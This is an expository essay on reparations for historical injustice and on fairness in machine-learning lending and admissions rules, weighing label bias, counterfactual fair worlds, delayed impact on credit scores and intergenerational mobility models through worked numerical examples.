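One reply bases a descendant's claim on wrongs that continue after she is conceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tom and Beulah, who are released from slavery, and their daughter Eulah. The government then denies the parents their civil rights and never compensates them. Both wrongs continue after Eulah's conception and keep the family poor, so she grows up with less than she would have had. Because these later wrongs did not cause her to exist, she can compare her life with the one she would have had if the government had paid her parents after she was conceived. If she is never compensated either, her own children can make the same argument.

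This answers the non-identity problem. It partly answers Sher's point about fading, since Tom and Beulah did not choose to raise their daughter in poverty. It also answers the objection that the slaveholders are dead, because the government that failed to pay still exists.

It does not fully answer Waldron's first objection, because someone still has to estimate what Tom and Beulah would have done with the money, although the estimate now covers one childhood instead of two centuries. Each later generation requires another estimate, because what Eulah's children lost depends on what Eulah was owed.

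Scholars disagree even about the first step. Robert Fullinwider argues that if the government had only protected civil and voting rights after 1865, much or all of slavery's legacy would have faded through Black people's own work, as poverty did for many European immigrants. According to the encyclopedia, this is too optimistic, because the immigrants arrived better prepared and white Americans were readier to befriend, teach and marry them. The legal scholar Boris Bittker, who argued similarly to Fullinwider, admitted that no science could model the United States as it would otherwise have been.

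### Debts that pass to heirs

Bernard Boxill proposed another reply in 1972, using the example of a stolen bicycle. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) explains that, in his example, an innocent person who receives the bicycle from the thief must return it, and that if the owner dies first, it should go to the owner's heir. Boxill argues that freed slaves were likewise owed a debt that nobody paid, and that their descendants have inherited the claim to it.

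Robert holds the claim as an heir, so it does not matter that he would not exist without slavery. His own well-being does not matter either, so a rich descendant could be owed as much as a poor one. The argument also answers Sher, at least on its face, because a debtor can't usually reduce a debt by showing that the creditor would have wasted the money.

Waldron's view that property rights fade also applies to inherited debts. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* rejects the argument on practical grounds, citing doubts about whether the debt exists, how large it is, what sums to subtract from it, and who owes it now. Estimating the size of the debt again raises the question of what would have happened, because choosing an interest rate is partly a guess about what the family could have earned with the money. A debt of $1,000 from 1865 grows to about $113,000 after 160 years at 3 per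 cent interest, and to about $11.2 million at 6 per cent.

To identify who owes the debt, the encyclopedia adapts John Locke's view that a wrongdoer's estate owes reparation before his children inherit it. It argues that most white citizens consented to their government's support for slavery, so the debt fell on nearly all the wealth they passed on. It acknowledges that abolitionists dissented and that dissenters in the Deep South suffered for it. Locke also put children's subsistence ahead of reparation, but according to the encyclopedia, the United States could pay without driving anyone into poverty.

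*Supersession-Proof Reparations* makes a more radical change by basing redress on the wrong itself instead of on any injury that followed. This avoids both the non-identity problem and the need to trace causes across generations. This approach suits an apology or public acknowledgement, but it is hard to see how a lender could use it to set a cut-off without an estimate of the injury.

### Reparation as building a just world

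In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that slavery and colonialism built a global order that still advantages some people and disadvantages others. On what he calls the constructive view, reparation is the project of replacing that order with a just one. Its goal is to build a future world rather than restore a lost one, but history explains how the present distribution arose and helps to determine who should bear the burden of changing it.

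This answers the non-identity problem because it does not require comparing a living person with a self who was never born. It also avoids Waldron's questions about what people would have chosen and Sher's about whether claims fade over time, since the size of the task depends on present injustice. The supersession thesis does not threaten it either, because both writers give priority to what people need now, though they can still disagree about how much has to change.

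Under the constructive view, the aim may no longer be redress as defined here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reparation has little to do with equality, since someone can be owed it while being better off than others. The constructive view might leave a prosperous heir with a sound claim with nothing, while a poor family without one might receive a good deal. The mortgage payments in So and colleagues' work are based on need rather than loss, so they fit this view better than they fit restoration.

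### Four choices in one family's claim

Anyone who keeps the counterfactual baseline has to make several choices that records can't settle. Suppose federal officials refused to insure a Black couple's mortgage on a $10,000 house in 1950. The house was worth $40,000 in 1975 and $90,000 in 1985, and is worth $400,000 today. The couple's granddaughter, born in 1985, is now applying for a loan.

The lender must first decide which wrongs to correct for. Without the refusal, the couple would have bought the house with the savings they had. They might have earned more and bought a better one if they had also not faced segregated schools and discrimination in hiring.

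An estimate of what would have happened also needs a starting date. Starting in 1950 raises the non-identity problem, because the granddaughter might never have been born if history had gone differently from then on. Starting at her conception avoids this problem, but her loss is then what she missed because nobody had compensated her family by that time, when the house was worth about $90,000.

The estimate also depends on the couple's later choices. In 1975 they moved to another city for work. If the lender assumes they would still have moved, they would have sold the house for $40,000, and what remains today depends on how they would have spent or invested the money. If it assumes they would have stayed, the family might now own a $400,000 house. A developer who matches ranks, as Bothmann and colleagues do, avoids modelling individual decisions by assuming that everyone would have kept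 their place in the order.

Finally, the lender has to decide who is owed. If the couple have five grandchildren and the claim passes to them equally, the granddaughter's share of the $400,000 house is $80,000. The other four may have equally good claims, but a lending rule can help them only if they apply for a loan.

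## School grades and simulated data as tests of accuracy

The granddaughter's lender could make all four choices carefully and still find that its new rule predicts repayment less accurately than the old one. Many researchers respond that this drop in accuracy may come from the records used to test the rules. If those records are biased, a fairer rule can look less accurate even when it is closer to the truth.

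Suppose a teacher underrates girls when she records which students she expects to pass an exam. An ordinary rule trained on her records reproduces her predictions, while a corrected rule predicts that one more girl will pass.

| Pupil | Teacher's record | Exam result | Ordinary rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Paul | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Rosa | fail | pass | fail | pass |
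| Tess | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The ordinary rule matches all four of the teacher's records but only three of the four exam results. The corrected rule matches three of the records and all four exam results.

The corrected rule does better because it passes Rosa, the right girl. If it had passed Tess instead, it would still pass half of each sex and match three of the teacher's records, but it would match only two exam results. Comparing pass rates or agreement with the biased record therefore would not show which correction is better.

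In this example, the exam provides the correct answer. But if Rosa had also failed the exam, because her school was worse than the boys' school, the unbiased answer would be the result she would have had at a better school. Nobody can observe that result, yet target-world accuracy depends on results like it.

### Early arguments against the trade-off

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assumed that every biased label has an underlying unbiased label, and that whoever recorded the biased one stayed as close to the unbiased one as their bias allowed. On that assumption, a developer can correct for the bias by giving some records more weight in training, without changing any labels. If a group gets too few favourable predictions, its favourable records are given more weight and its unfavourable ones less.

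They tested this on images of handwritten digits, after relabelling a random fifth of the training images as "2". A model trained on the faulty labels classified 88.2 per cent of new images correctly. Re-weighting raised this to 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent of a model trained on the true labels. But the researchers set the method's target to the true share of 2s, which was 10 per cent, and a lender does not know the equivalent figure for its applicants.

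In the same year, Wick, Panda and Tristan published the best-known simulation, *Unlocking Fairness*. They generated fair data and then added label bias, which changes some people's recorded outcomes, or selection bias, which leaves some people out of the records. Models trained on the biased data could score better on the fair data with a fairness correction than without one (Favier, Calders and colleagues, *How to be fair?*, 2024).

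The simulation also showed that a biased record can mislead. As label bias grew, an uncorrected model matched the biased labels less well at first, then better again. When bias is extreme, group membership almost determines the label, so the label is easy to predict.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that one can always find "ideal" data on which a fair rule is also the most accurate. Their measure of fairness requires the rule to reject suitable people equally often in each group. In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 and these averages:

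| | Suitable people | Unsuitable people |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 4 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged group | 4 | 1 |

If half of each group is suitable, the most accurate cut-off for each group is halfway between the averages of its suitable and unsuitable members, which is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged. (The paper prints 1.5 for the second figure, apparently by mistake.) These cut-offs reject 2.3 per cent of suitable people in the advantaged group and 6.7 per cent in the disadvantaged. A cut-off of 2 for everyone equalises the two rates, but it admits more unsuitable people from the disadvantaged group, raising that group's total error from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent.

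If the data are changed so that unsuitable people in the disadvantaged group also average 0, the cut-off of 2 is the most accurate for both groups, and each group has an error of 2.3 per cent.

This ideal world is a strange one to aim for, because its only difference from the actual world is that some disadvantaged people do worse in the exam. The theorem guarantees that suitable data exist, but those data need not describe a just society. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of ideal data may qualify, and suggest choosing the set closest to the real data.

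They also show that a developer can equalise the rejection rates with less loss of accuracy if a second test helps to separate suitable from unsuitable people in the disadvantaged group. In their example, using the second test reduces the fair rule's error in the actual world from 9.1 to about 7.3 per cent.

### Why several fairness measures hold in the FiND world

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* explains these findings causally. In the FiND world, the protected attribute A affects neither people's outcomes Y* nor the facts X* used to predict them, so A is independent of X* and Y* taken together. A prediction Ŷ* calculated from X* alone is therefore also independent of A, as is any combination of Ŷ* and Y*.

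Every statistic based on predictions and outcomes must then be equal across groups, apart from chance. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people in each group would repay a loan, and that a model approves 55, of whom 50 would repay. In both groups:

- the model approves 55 per cent of people, which satisfies demographic parity;
- it approves 50 of the 60 who would repay and 5 of the 40 who would not, which satisfies equalised odds;
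- 50 of the 55 people it approves would repay, so an approval means the same thing in each group.

This does not refute the impossibility theorem, which makes an exception for groups with equal base rates. The paper justifies equal base rates by assuming that the actual differences come entirely from past discrimination and faulty data collection.

A developer who removes only one policy can't rely on this result, because base rates can still differ in the target world, as they do for the lender's two groups.

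### Eleven models on four sets of test data

To test the theory, the researchers simulated people applying for credit. Half belonged to a disadvantaged group, and membership affected how much people asked for, their debts and whether they repaid. For the FiND world, they used the same equations but treated everyone as a member of the advantaged group. They generated 10,000 people for each world and repeated the simulation 25 times. They also applied the two adjustment methods, fairadapt and warping by residuals, to the simulated actual-world data.

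They then trained eleven models on the unadjusted data to minimise

prediction error + λ × |average prediction for one group − average prediction for the other|.

The first model had λ = 0, so its training did not take the gap between groups into account. The researchers then raised λ in equal steps up to the value that brought the gap below one percentage point. They scored all eleven models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

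On unadjusted test data, the AUC fell as the gap closed, which is the familiar trade-off. On the FiND data and both sets of adjusted data, the AUC rose as the gap closed. The models were the same each time, so whether the AUC rose or fell depended on the test data.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the penalty, then trained and tested a model within each world. They did the same with 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022, for which no FiND data exist. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points.

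| Data | Favourable or positive predictions | False positives | False negatives | Predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unadjusted | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, FiND | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.893 |
| Wisconsin, unadjusted | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.716 |
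| Wisconsin, fairadapt | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.712 |
| Wisconsin, warping | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.713 |

Adjustment closed most of the large gaps and hardly changed the AUC. In the simulation, it slightly widened the already small gap in predictive value. As with the German loan records, scores from different worlds can't be ranked against each other.

The Wisconsin results are harder to interpret because the outcome is whether a lender approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. An accurate model therefore predicts what lenders did, or what they would supposedly have done in the FiND world. Lenders approved 67.9 per cent of white applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants, and adjustment raised the Black approval rate to about 68 per cent. Penalising the gap again lowered the AUC on unadjusted data and raised it on adjusted data, but the changes were small, partly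 because only 5.2 per cent of the applicants were Black.

The researchers propose this pattern as a check for developers who have no FiND data. If the AUC rises as the penalty grows, they conclude that the adjustment has come close to the FiND world. But the pattern mainly shows that the adjustment has closed the gap between groups. An adjustment that improved the records of the wrong Black applicants, like the rule that passed Tess instead of Rosa, might produce the same pattern.

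### Pupils with two sets of labels

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested accuracy against labels that no adjustment method had produced. They used the SchoolPerformance dataset, which Lenders and Calders introduced in 2023 and which has 856 records of school pupils. One set of labels gives the pupils' actual results. The other set, used as the biased labels, comes from people who read some facts about each pupil and guessed whether he or she would succeed.

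The researchers trained models on the guesses with ten fairness methods, at several strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They measured fairness by pupils' sex and parents' education. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results.

The ranking of the methods also changed. Those with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested against the guesses did worse when tested against the actual results. A likely reason is that methods that keep as much agreement with the guesses as possible also keep more of the guessers' prejudice. If so, the standard way of comparing fairness methods can rank the wrong ones highest.

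This is one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues call for more like it. They also compared the methods on much larger US census datasets, which have no second set of labels. When they predicted who had public health insurance, stricter limits on unfairness generally lowered performance. Without better labels, they could not check whether the stricter models were closer to the truth.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one about FiND worlds, because the pupils' real results are outcomes in the actual world. The fairer models predicted those results better because the guessers had been wrong. Defrance and colleagues accept that some bias probably remains in the results themselves. If girls or the children of less educated parents had worse schooling, their results reflect it, and the dataset doesn't include the results they would have had otherwise.

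The experiment is a good guide for a lender that trains its algorithm on loan officers' past approvals and can later see who repaid. It is a poor guide if the training records already show repayment and the worry is that a past policy left some families too poor to repay.

### Accuracy that follows from the definition

Fairness and accuracy agree in the FiND world because, by definition, groups in it do not differ. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar assumption about university admissions. The paper takes it as "self-evident" that students' true potential has the same distribution in every social group, and treats university grades as a biased measure of that potential. It acknowledges in a footnote that the assumption may fail for some outcomes. When it does, a model can appear accurate when tested against the assumed truth and still be wrong about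 the students.

Accuracy in a target world therefore can't help anyone choose the target. A rule that approves 45 people in the lender's group B is perfectly accurate if those 45 would have passed without the past policy, while a rule that approves 60 is perfectly accurate in a FiND world where those 60 would have passed. The choice between the two targets depends on history and ethics.

Simulations can't show which target to use, because the researchers choose it in advance. Outside a simulation, there is usually only one history to compare with, though the kidney patients' laboratory reports nearly provided a second.

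### Records that a fair world could not have produced

Data can sometimes rule out an assumed fair world, even though they can't confirm one. Favier and colleagues give an invented dataset in which men and women with different degrees receive a favourable or unfavourable outcome, such as a job offer or a rejection:

| Highest degree | Favourable outcomes, men | Favourable outcomes, women |
|---|---|---|
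| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

Suppose that men and women had equal rates of favourable outcomes in the fair world, and that label bias then changed some outcomes at random, with probabilities that depended only on a person's sex and fair outcome. Every man with a doctorate has a favourable record, so the bias can't have changed men's outcomes from favourable to unfavourable. No man with only a bachelor's degree has a favourable record, so it can't have changed them the other way either. The men's records must therefore be correct, and the fair rate for both sexes must be the men's recorded rate of 71 per cent.

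Two-thirds of the women with doctorates have favourable records, so at least two-thirds of the outcomes that would be favourable for women in a fair world must have remained favourable despite the bias. The data include ten women with favourable outcomes, so the fair world would have at most 15, or 41 per cent of the women, and no single rate of favourable outcomes fits both sexes.

In general, for each group the fair rate must lie between

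1 − (unfavourable share of the group / highest unfavourable share at any degree level)

and

favourable share of the group / highest favourable share at any degree level.

For women the limits are 27 and 41 per cent, and for men both are 71 per cent. If the groups' ranges do not overlap, the developer has to give up either equal rates or this account of the bias. (The argument assumes that people with favourable fair outcomes were still the likelier ones to have favourable records.)

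The same data do fit a different fair world, where men and women with the same degree have equal chances and bias later removes a third of the women's favourable outcomes. Restoring those outcomes would raise the women's rate to 41 per cent. The rest of the gap would remain, because fewer women in the data have higher degrees.

Passing the test proves little. Another of the paper's simulated datasets is compatible with any fair rate from 33 to 67 per cent, and a developer would need outside evidence to choose one. The test also assumes that the bias did not affect people's degrees. If a university had excluded women from its doctoral programmes, the test would not detect that bias. Redlining also affected both families' wealth and lenders' decisions, so a lender could not use this test to check a redress target.

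### Missing borrowers

Selection bias causes a different problem, because closing the gap in the available records can move a model further from the fair one. Suppose half the people in each of the lender's groups have steady jobs and repay 80 per cent of the time, while the other half repay 20 per cent of the time. Each group's true repayment rate is then 50 per cent. If half of group B's repayers are missing from the files, 75 of its 100 people remain, 30 with steady jobs and 45 without.

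If a model gives everyone the correct chance, 80 or 20 per cent, its predictions now average 44 per cent for B and 50 per cent for A. The lender may try to remove this six-point gap, although the predictions are correct. Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap generally remains when selection works against one group and not the other.

This explains why several methods that enforced parity on the biased sample overcorrected in the simulation by Wick and colleagues. A model that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample stayed close to the fair answers, even though that sample had no labels. The check that *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* proposes has the same weakness as those methods, since it treats a gap of zero in the available data as a sign of the FiND world.

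In simulations by Favier and colleagues, a method that changes how the model trains worked best against label bias but did poorly against selection bias. Re-weighting should in theory have suited selection bias, but it did worse than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

Selection bias is easy to overlook in practice. Favier and colleagues suspect it in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The authority's fraud data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch citizens for the same offence.

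### Bias that changes the order within a group

Warping assumes that bias never changes how people rank within their group. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, show that many other fairness methods rely on the same assumption without stating it. For yes-or-no decisions, they prove that separate cut-offs for each group can reproduce every best fair decision only if the assumption holds, apart from some conditions on people whose outcome is certain.

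Earlier papers proved that separate cut-offs for each group are the best way to satisfy a fairness measure. Favier and Calders call this conclusion tautological, because those papers define the best rule as the one that fits the records most closely. They also cite experiments in which many fairness methods reordered people within groups. Reordering might be right if bias had disturbed the order, but some of these methods are designed to stay faithful to the records, and that aim gives no reason to reorder anyone.

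One example is a hiring model that favours men and infers sex from the wording of a CV. A man who writes about himself as "he" benefits, while an equally qualified man who writes "I" may not. Adjusting women's records to match men's would leave the second man's record unchanged, and his low score would count as correct on a test set made the same way.

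## College places and loans when the rule is used in the actual world

A rule can have perfect target-world accuracy and still hurt the people it was meant to help, because they have to repay their loans and pass their courses in the actual world. Suppose an applicant in the lender's group B would have had an 80 per cent chance of repaying if the past policy had never existed. The policy cost her family its savings, so her actual chance is 50 per cent. If the lender approves her because of the 80 per cent figure, she takes on a loan with a 50 per cent chance of default.

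### Credit scores after a loan

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what a loan does to a borrower's credit score. In their simulation, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 50 per cent chance loses 37.5. Borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds, so the applicant above would have gained from the loan in the target world but will probably lose from it in this one.

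If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank can expect to profit only from borrowers with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. This threshold is higher than the one above which borrowers gain on average, so in the model a bank that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score. But it does turn away people between the two thresholds, who would gain on average from a loan.

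Suppose the 100 applicants in group B have the repayment chances below, and the lender approves the safest first:

| Approved in B | Repayment chance of those added | Average score change across B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (unadjusted rule) | 90% | +15.8 |
| 45 (redress target) | 70% | +16.9 |
| 60 (parity target) | 50% | +11.3 |
| 100 (everyone) | 20% | −30.8 |

Liu and colleagues call this pattern the outcome curve. As a lender approves more of a group, the group's average score change rises to a peak, then falls and eventually becomes negative. In their terms, a group suffers relative harm when it does worse than it would under a profit-seeking bank, as it does here with 60 approvals, and active harm when its average score drops. Redress does best in the table only because its 15 extra borrowers have a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If their chance were 50 per cent, the average gain would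 be 10.1 points, less than under the unadjusted rule.

Demographic parity causes active harm when two conditions both hold. Lending to the disadvantaged group at the rate the bank would choose for the other group must lower the disadvantaged group's average score, and the disadvantaged group must be a small enough part of the population. Its size matters because the bank has to pick one approval rate for everyone, and the larger group has more effect on its profit. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay can also lead to too many loans. When the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally, this rule can instead lead to fewer loans than the bank would make without it.

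Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black people making up 18 per cent of the population. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people. Requiring equal approval rates among those who would repay had about the same effect as maximising profit. When the bank lost ten times as much, it lent so cautiously that neither fairness rule lowered Black people's average score.

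The reason for a low score matters too. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends them too little, and fairness rules are more likely to help. That supports a correction for applicants whose records understate their ability to repay, but not for the applicant whose 50 per cent score is correct because her family's savings are gone.

The model covers a single round of lending, assumes that refused applicants' credit scores stay the same, and measures only credit scores. It therefore omits the loss to a family that is refused a loan and never gets to buy a house, although much of the purpose of a redress target is to make up for such losses.

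Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could drop fairness rules and choose the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. In the table that means 45 approvals. The lender would need to know how loans change scores, but not the history of the past policy. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces a known formula for those changes with records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions.

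### College policies that everyone would reject

A loan that ends in default hurts the borrower and the bank. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal definitions of fairness can do similar harm in college admissions, leaving a college with fewer graduates and a less diverse class.

The definitions of fairness can be sorted into two families. One compares applicants by what would happen to them after a decision. For example, a college might have to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and do likewise among those who would not. The other family limits the effect of race on the decision, as in counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

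A policy is Pareto dominated if another policy that fits the same number of places is at least as good in every decision-maker's eyes and better in at least one's. It is strongly dominated if every decision-maker prefers the alternative. The decision-makers in the paper value a place given to an applicant at

chance of graduating + λ if the applicant belongs to the target group,

where the target group might be one that colleges have historically under-admitted. They disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, but nobody's λ is negative.

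A hypothetical college has 100 places and 200 applicants, half of whom are from the target group. High scorers have a 90 per cent chance of graduating and low scorers have a 50 per cent chance. The target group has 40 high scorers and the other group has 60.

| Policy | Admitted from target group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 70 |
| 40 high and 12 low scorers from the target group, 48 high scorers from the other | 52 | 85 |

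Whatever weight the decision-makers put on diversity, they prefer the second policy, so the lottery is strongly dominated.

The paper's simulation has 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, and places for half of all applicants. Members of the target group have had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers both their preparation and their test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy under each definition, and in every case found another policy that produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

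They then proved that this is almost always so for most of the definitions. Any policy that is not dominated sets one cut-off for each group, since otherwise the college could replace a weaker student with a stronger one from the same group. With two groups, choosing one cut-off determines the other because the number of places is fixed, so a single fairness condition sets both. But the definitions impose further conditions, such as equal admission rates both among students who would graduate and among those who would not. The same cut-offs could meet these conditions only by a coincidence that a slight change in the applicants would undo.

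The theorem does not measure the loss. A policy that produces one graduate fewer than it could, with the same diversity, is also dominated.

### When fairness requires a lottery

In the simulation, the best policy under counterfactual fairness was to give every applicant a 50 per cent chance of admission, whatever their race or score. The same policy was best under path-specific fairness when the college blocked the route from race through educational opportunity to test scores.

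Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 70 per cent chance. Fairness requires this to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had as members of the other group. No chance is above 70 per cent, so the average can reach 70 only if each of those scores also brings a 70 per cent chance. The same argument applied in the other direction shows that everyone must have the same chance, which is 50 per cent because there are places for half the applicants.

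This proof assumes that race affects every fact the college uses to choose applicants. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age, though still not by test score. The proof also assumes that a person with any given score would have some chance of getting any other score as a member of the other group.

The second assumption fails in the invented law school described earlier, where being white adds exactly ten points to everyone's score. That school can admit Black applicants who score above 65 and white applicants who score above 75 and still be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant effects to be rare. Methods that match ranks, like warping, similarly avoid the lottery because they give each person exactly one counterfactual score. Those methods can therefore use test scores only because of the assumption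 about ranks, which nobody can test.

Definitions that compare people on only some of their recorded facts, like the one Nabi and Shpitser use, also avoid the lottery, but the policies they produce are usually still dominated. A definition that requires the same share of rejected applicants of each race to have been capable of graduating can sometimes avoid domination, but not in common cases where the target group has a lower graduation rate.

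### Goods that the theorem leaves out

The decision-makers in this argument care only about graduation and the number of students from the target group. They count every admitted student who graduates, including those who would have graduated from another college. Nilforoshan and colleagues would let a college consider other goods too, and then choose the policy with the best expected results. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reuses the admissions example and accepts the result, but proposes a measure of unfairness, based on how decisions affect people's lives, that many undominated policies can satisfy.

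The theorem assumes that all decision-makers rank the applicants within a group in the same order. A person who wants redress may think a place is owed to a student whose school the state underfunded, and would rank her above a better-prepared student of the same race. The theorem does not cover that person's preferences.

If the lender applies the redress rule by lowering the cut-off for group B until 45 people pass, it keeps one cut-off for each group, and the policy may well be undominated. If it instead looks for the 15 families whom the past policy harmed, it will pass over some wealthier people in B. Replacing a harmed family with a wealthier one from B would keep the number of loans to B the same and raise repayments, so the more precise redress is the worse policy by the paper's measure. Someone who thinks the lender owes the loan to the harmed family would not consider that replacement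 an improvement.

This reply is limited because a college place is unlike a sum of money. A student who drops out with debts has received little of what the college owed her. The reply also doesn't support using the lottery, which gives a student from the underfunded school the same chance as everyone else and so provides no redress.

### Opportunity across generations

The college in the last example considers only its current students. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) models a society that also considers later generations, and finds that such a society may prefer disadvantaged applicants even if it has no interest in equality.

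The model divides people into an advantaged and a disadvantaged class, and ability ranges from 0 to 1 in both. Society can offer an opportunity, such as college, to a share α of each generation. A disadvantaged person succeeds with probability σ × ability, and an advantaged person with probability σ × ability + τ. Disadvantaged people who succeed join the advantaged class, and so do their children. Society's goal is to maximise the total value of successes over all generations, where a success in each generation is worth γ times as much as one in the generation before, and γ is below 1.

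If only one generation mattered, society would choose the people most likely to succeed. Let σ be 0.6 and τ be 0.4. A disadvantaged applicant with an ability of 0.9 then has a 54 per cent chance of success, and an advantaged applicant with an ability of 0.3 has a 58 per cent chance. Over many generations, the disadvantaged applicant may be the better choice, because her success also gives her descendants the 40 percentage points that come with advantage. She is also more able, and the best policy in this model never prefers a less able disadvantaged person to a more able advantaged one.

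The preference ends when the disadvantaged class shrinks to this share of the population:

1 − (ασ / 2τ) × [1 + √(1 + 2τγ / (1 − γ))].

(The share can't fall below zero or exceed 1 − α.) With places for 20 per cent of people, the formula gives:

| Value of the next generation relative to this one (γ) | Share still disadvantaged when the preference ends |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.98 | 0%, so the preference never ends |

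More places and a smaller advantage also make the preference last longer, because society then gives up less by admitting disadvantaged people.

Afterwards, both classes face the same cut-off, and no disadvantaged person can reach it. In the middle row, the ablest disadvantaged applicant has a 60 per cent chance of success, while the weakest advantaged applicant who gets a place has about a 79 per cent chance. Society stops there because it has enough advantaged people to fill its places well, and 42 per cent of the population remain disadvantaged.

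Redress would instead end when the people harmed had recovered what they lost, which could be sooner or later than the formula implies. The model leaves out past wrongs, so nobody has to estimate their effects. But a family that became poor through bad luck then has the same claim to help as one that the government robbed, and the case for helping either family disappears if helping no longer produces a net benefit.

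Heidari and Kleinberg's model covers class but not race, and they note that well-off Black Americans are more likely than well-off white Americans to lose that status. When they made it easier for advantaged families to lose their position than for disadvantaged families to gain one, the preference had to continue indefinitely to keep the disadvantaged class from growing again. The model also assumes that society can observe ability perfectly and that the size of the advantage never changes, so it is better evidence that such a preference can be worthwhile than a guide to how long one should last.

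### Simulations from 2026

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) reverses the argument about Pareto domination. It compares lending policies after each has changed the people it lends to, and shows that a fairer policy can then dominate a less fair one.

Approving someone at the lender's break-even point costs it nothing on average. If approval also tends to make that person a better customer next time, the lender should approve slightly more people than would maximise its profit today. On Liu and colleagues' numbers, a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, the break-even point, gains 30 credit-score points on average. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in such cases a policy that gives more weight to the worse-off group can cost the lender less and also be fairer. If the aim is instead to equalise the groups, which may mean fewer approvals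 for the better-off one, the lender benefits only if its gain on one group also outweighs its loss on the other.

They also warn that accuracy can be a misleading way to judge a lender. A lender whose loans have ruined people can become more accurate as a result, because borrowers who are certain to default are easy to refuse correctly.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, let the applicants respond as well. Their simulated lender serves 12,000 men and 12,000 women. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has had more approvals, and the lender anticipates these responses as it learns a policy.

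| Lender's aim | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain for each 1 gained by women | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.5 |
| Profit and equal approval of creditworthy people | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.4 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 47 | 1.05 | 4.9 |

The second lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at equal rates, after which the fairness requirement had no further effect. Men started out wealthier, applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5 to 7 per cent and then fell to 1.8 per cent.

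The third lender kept the groups close together but gave up about a third of the maximum profit. Men began ahead and still gained slightly more, so the lender seems to have done more to prevent a new gap than to close the old one. The simulation also makes risky loans look safer than they are, because borrowers who default lose no wealth. In Liu and colleagues' model, generous lending does harm mainly through default.

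Real lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. In the simulated lending of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), fairness methods that ignored these missing outcomes behaved much like a method with no fairness aim. The paper's own method matched the fairness of one that had access to every outcome, but with the wrong settings it approved too many people and widened the disparity it was meant to reduce.

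### Changing the prediction, the threshold or the circumstances

Suppose the lender earns $1,000 from a repaid loan, a default costs it $4,000, and it usually requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment. It can respond in three ways to the applicant whose chance of repaying is 50 per cent but would have been 80 per cent without the past policy.

| Response | Her expected score change | Lender's expected profit |
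|---|---|---|
| Refuse her | 0 | 0 |
| Change the prediction to 80 per cent and approve her | −37.5 | −$1,500 |
| Lower the threshold to 50 per cent and approve her | −37.5 | −$1,500 |
| Change her circumstances so that her chance really is 80 per cent, then approve her | +30 | 0 |

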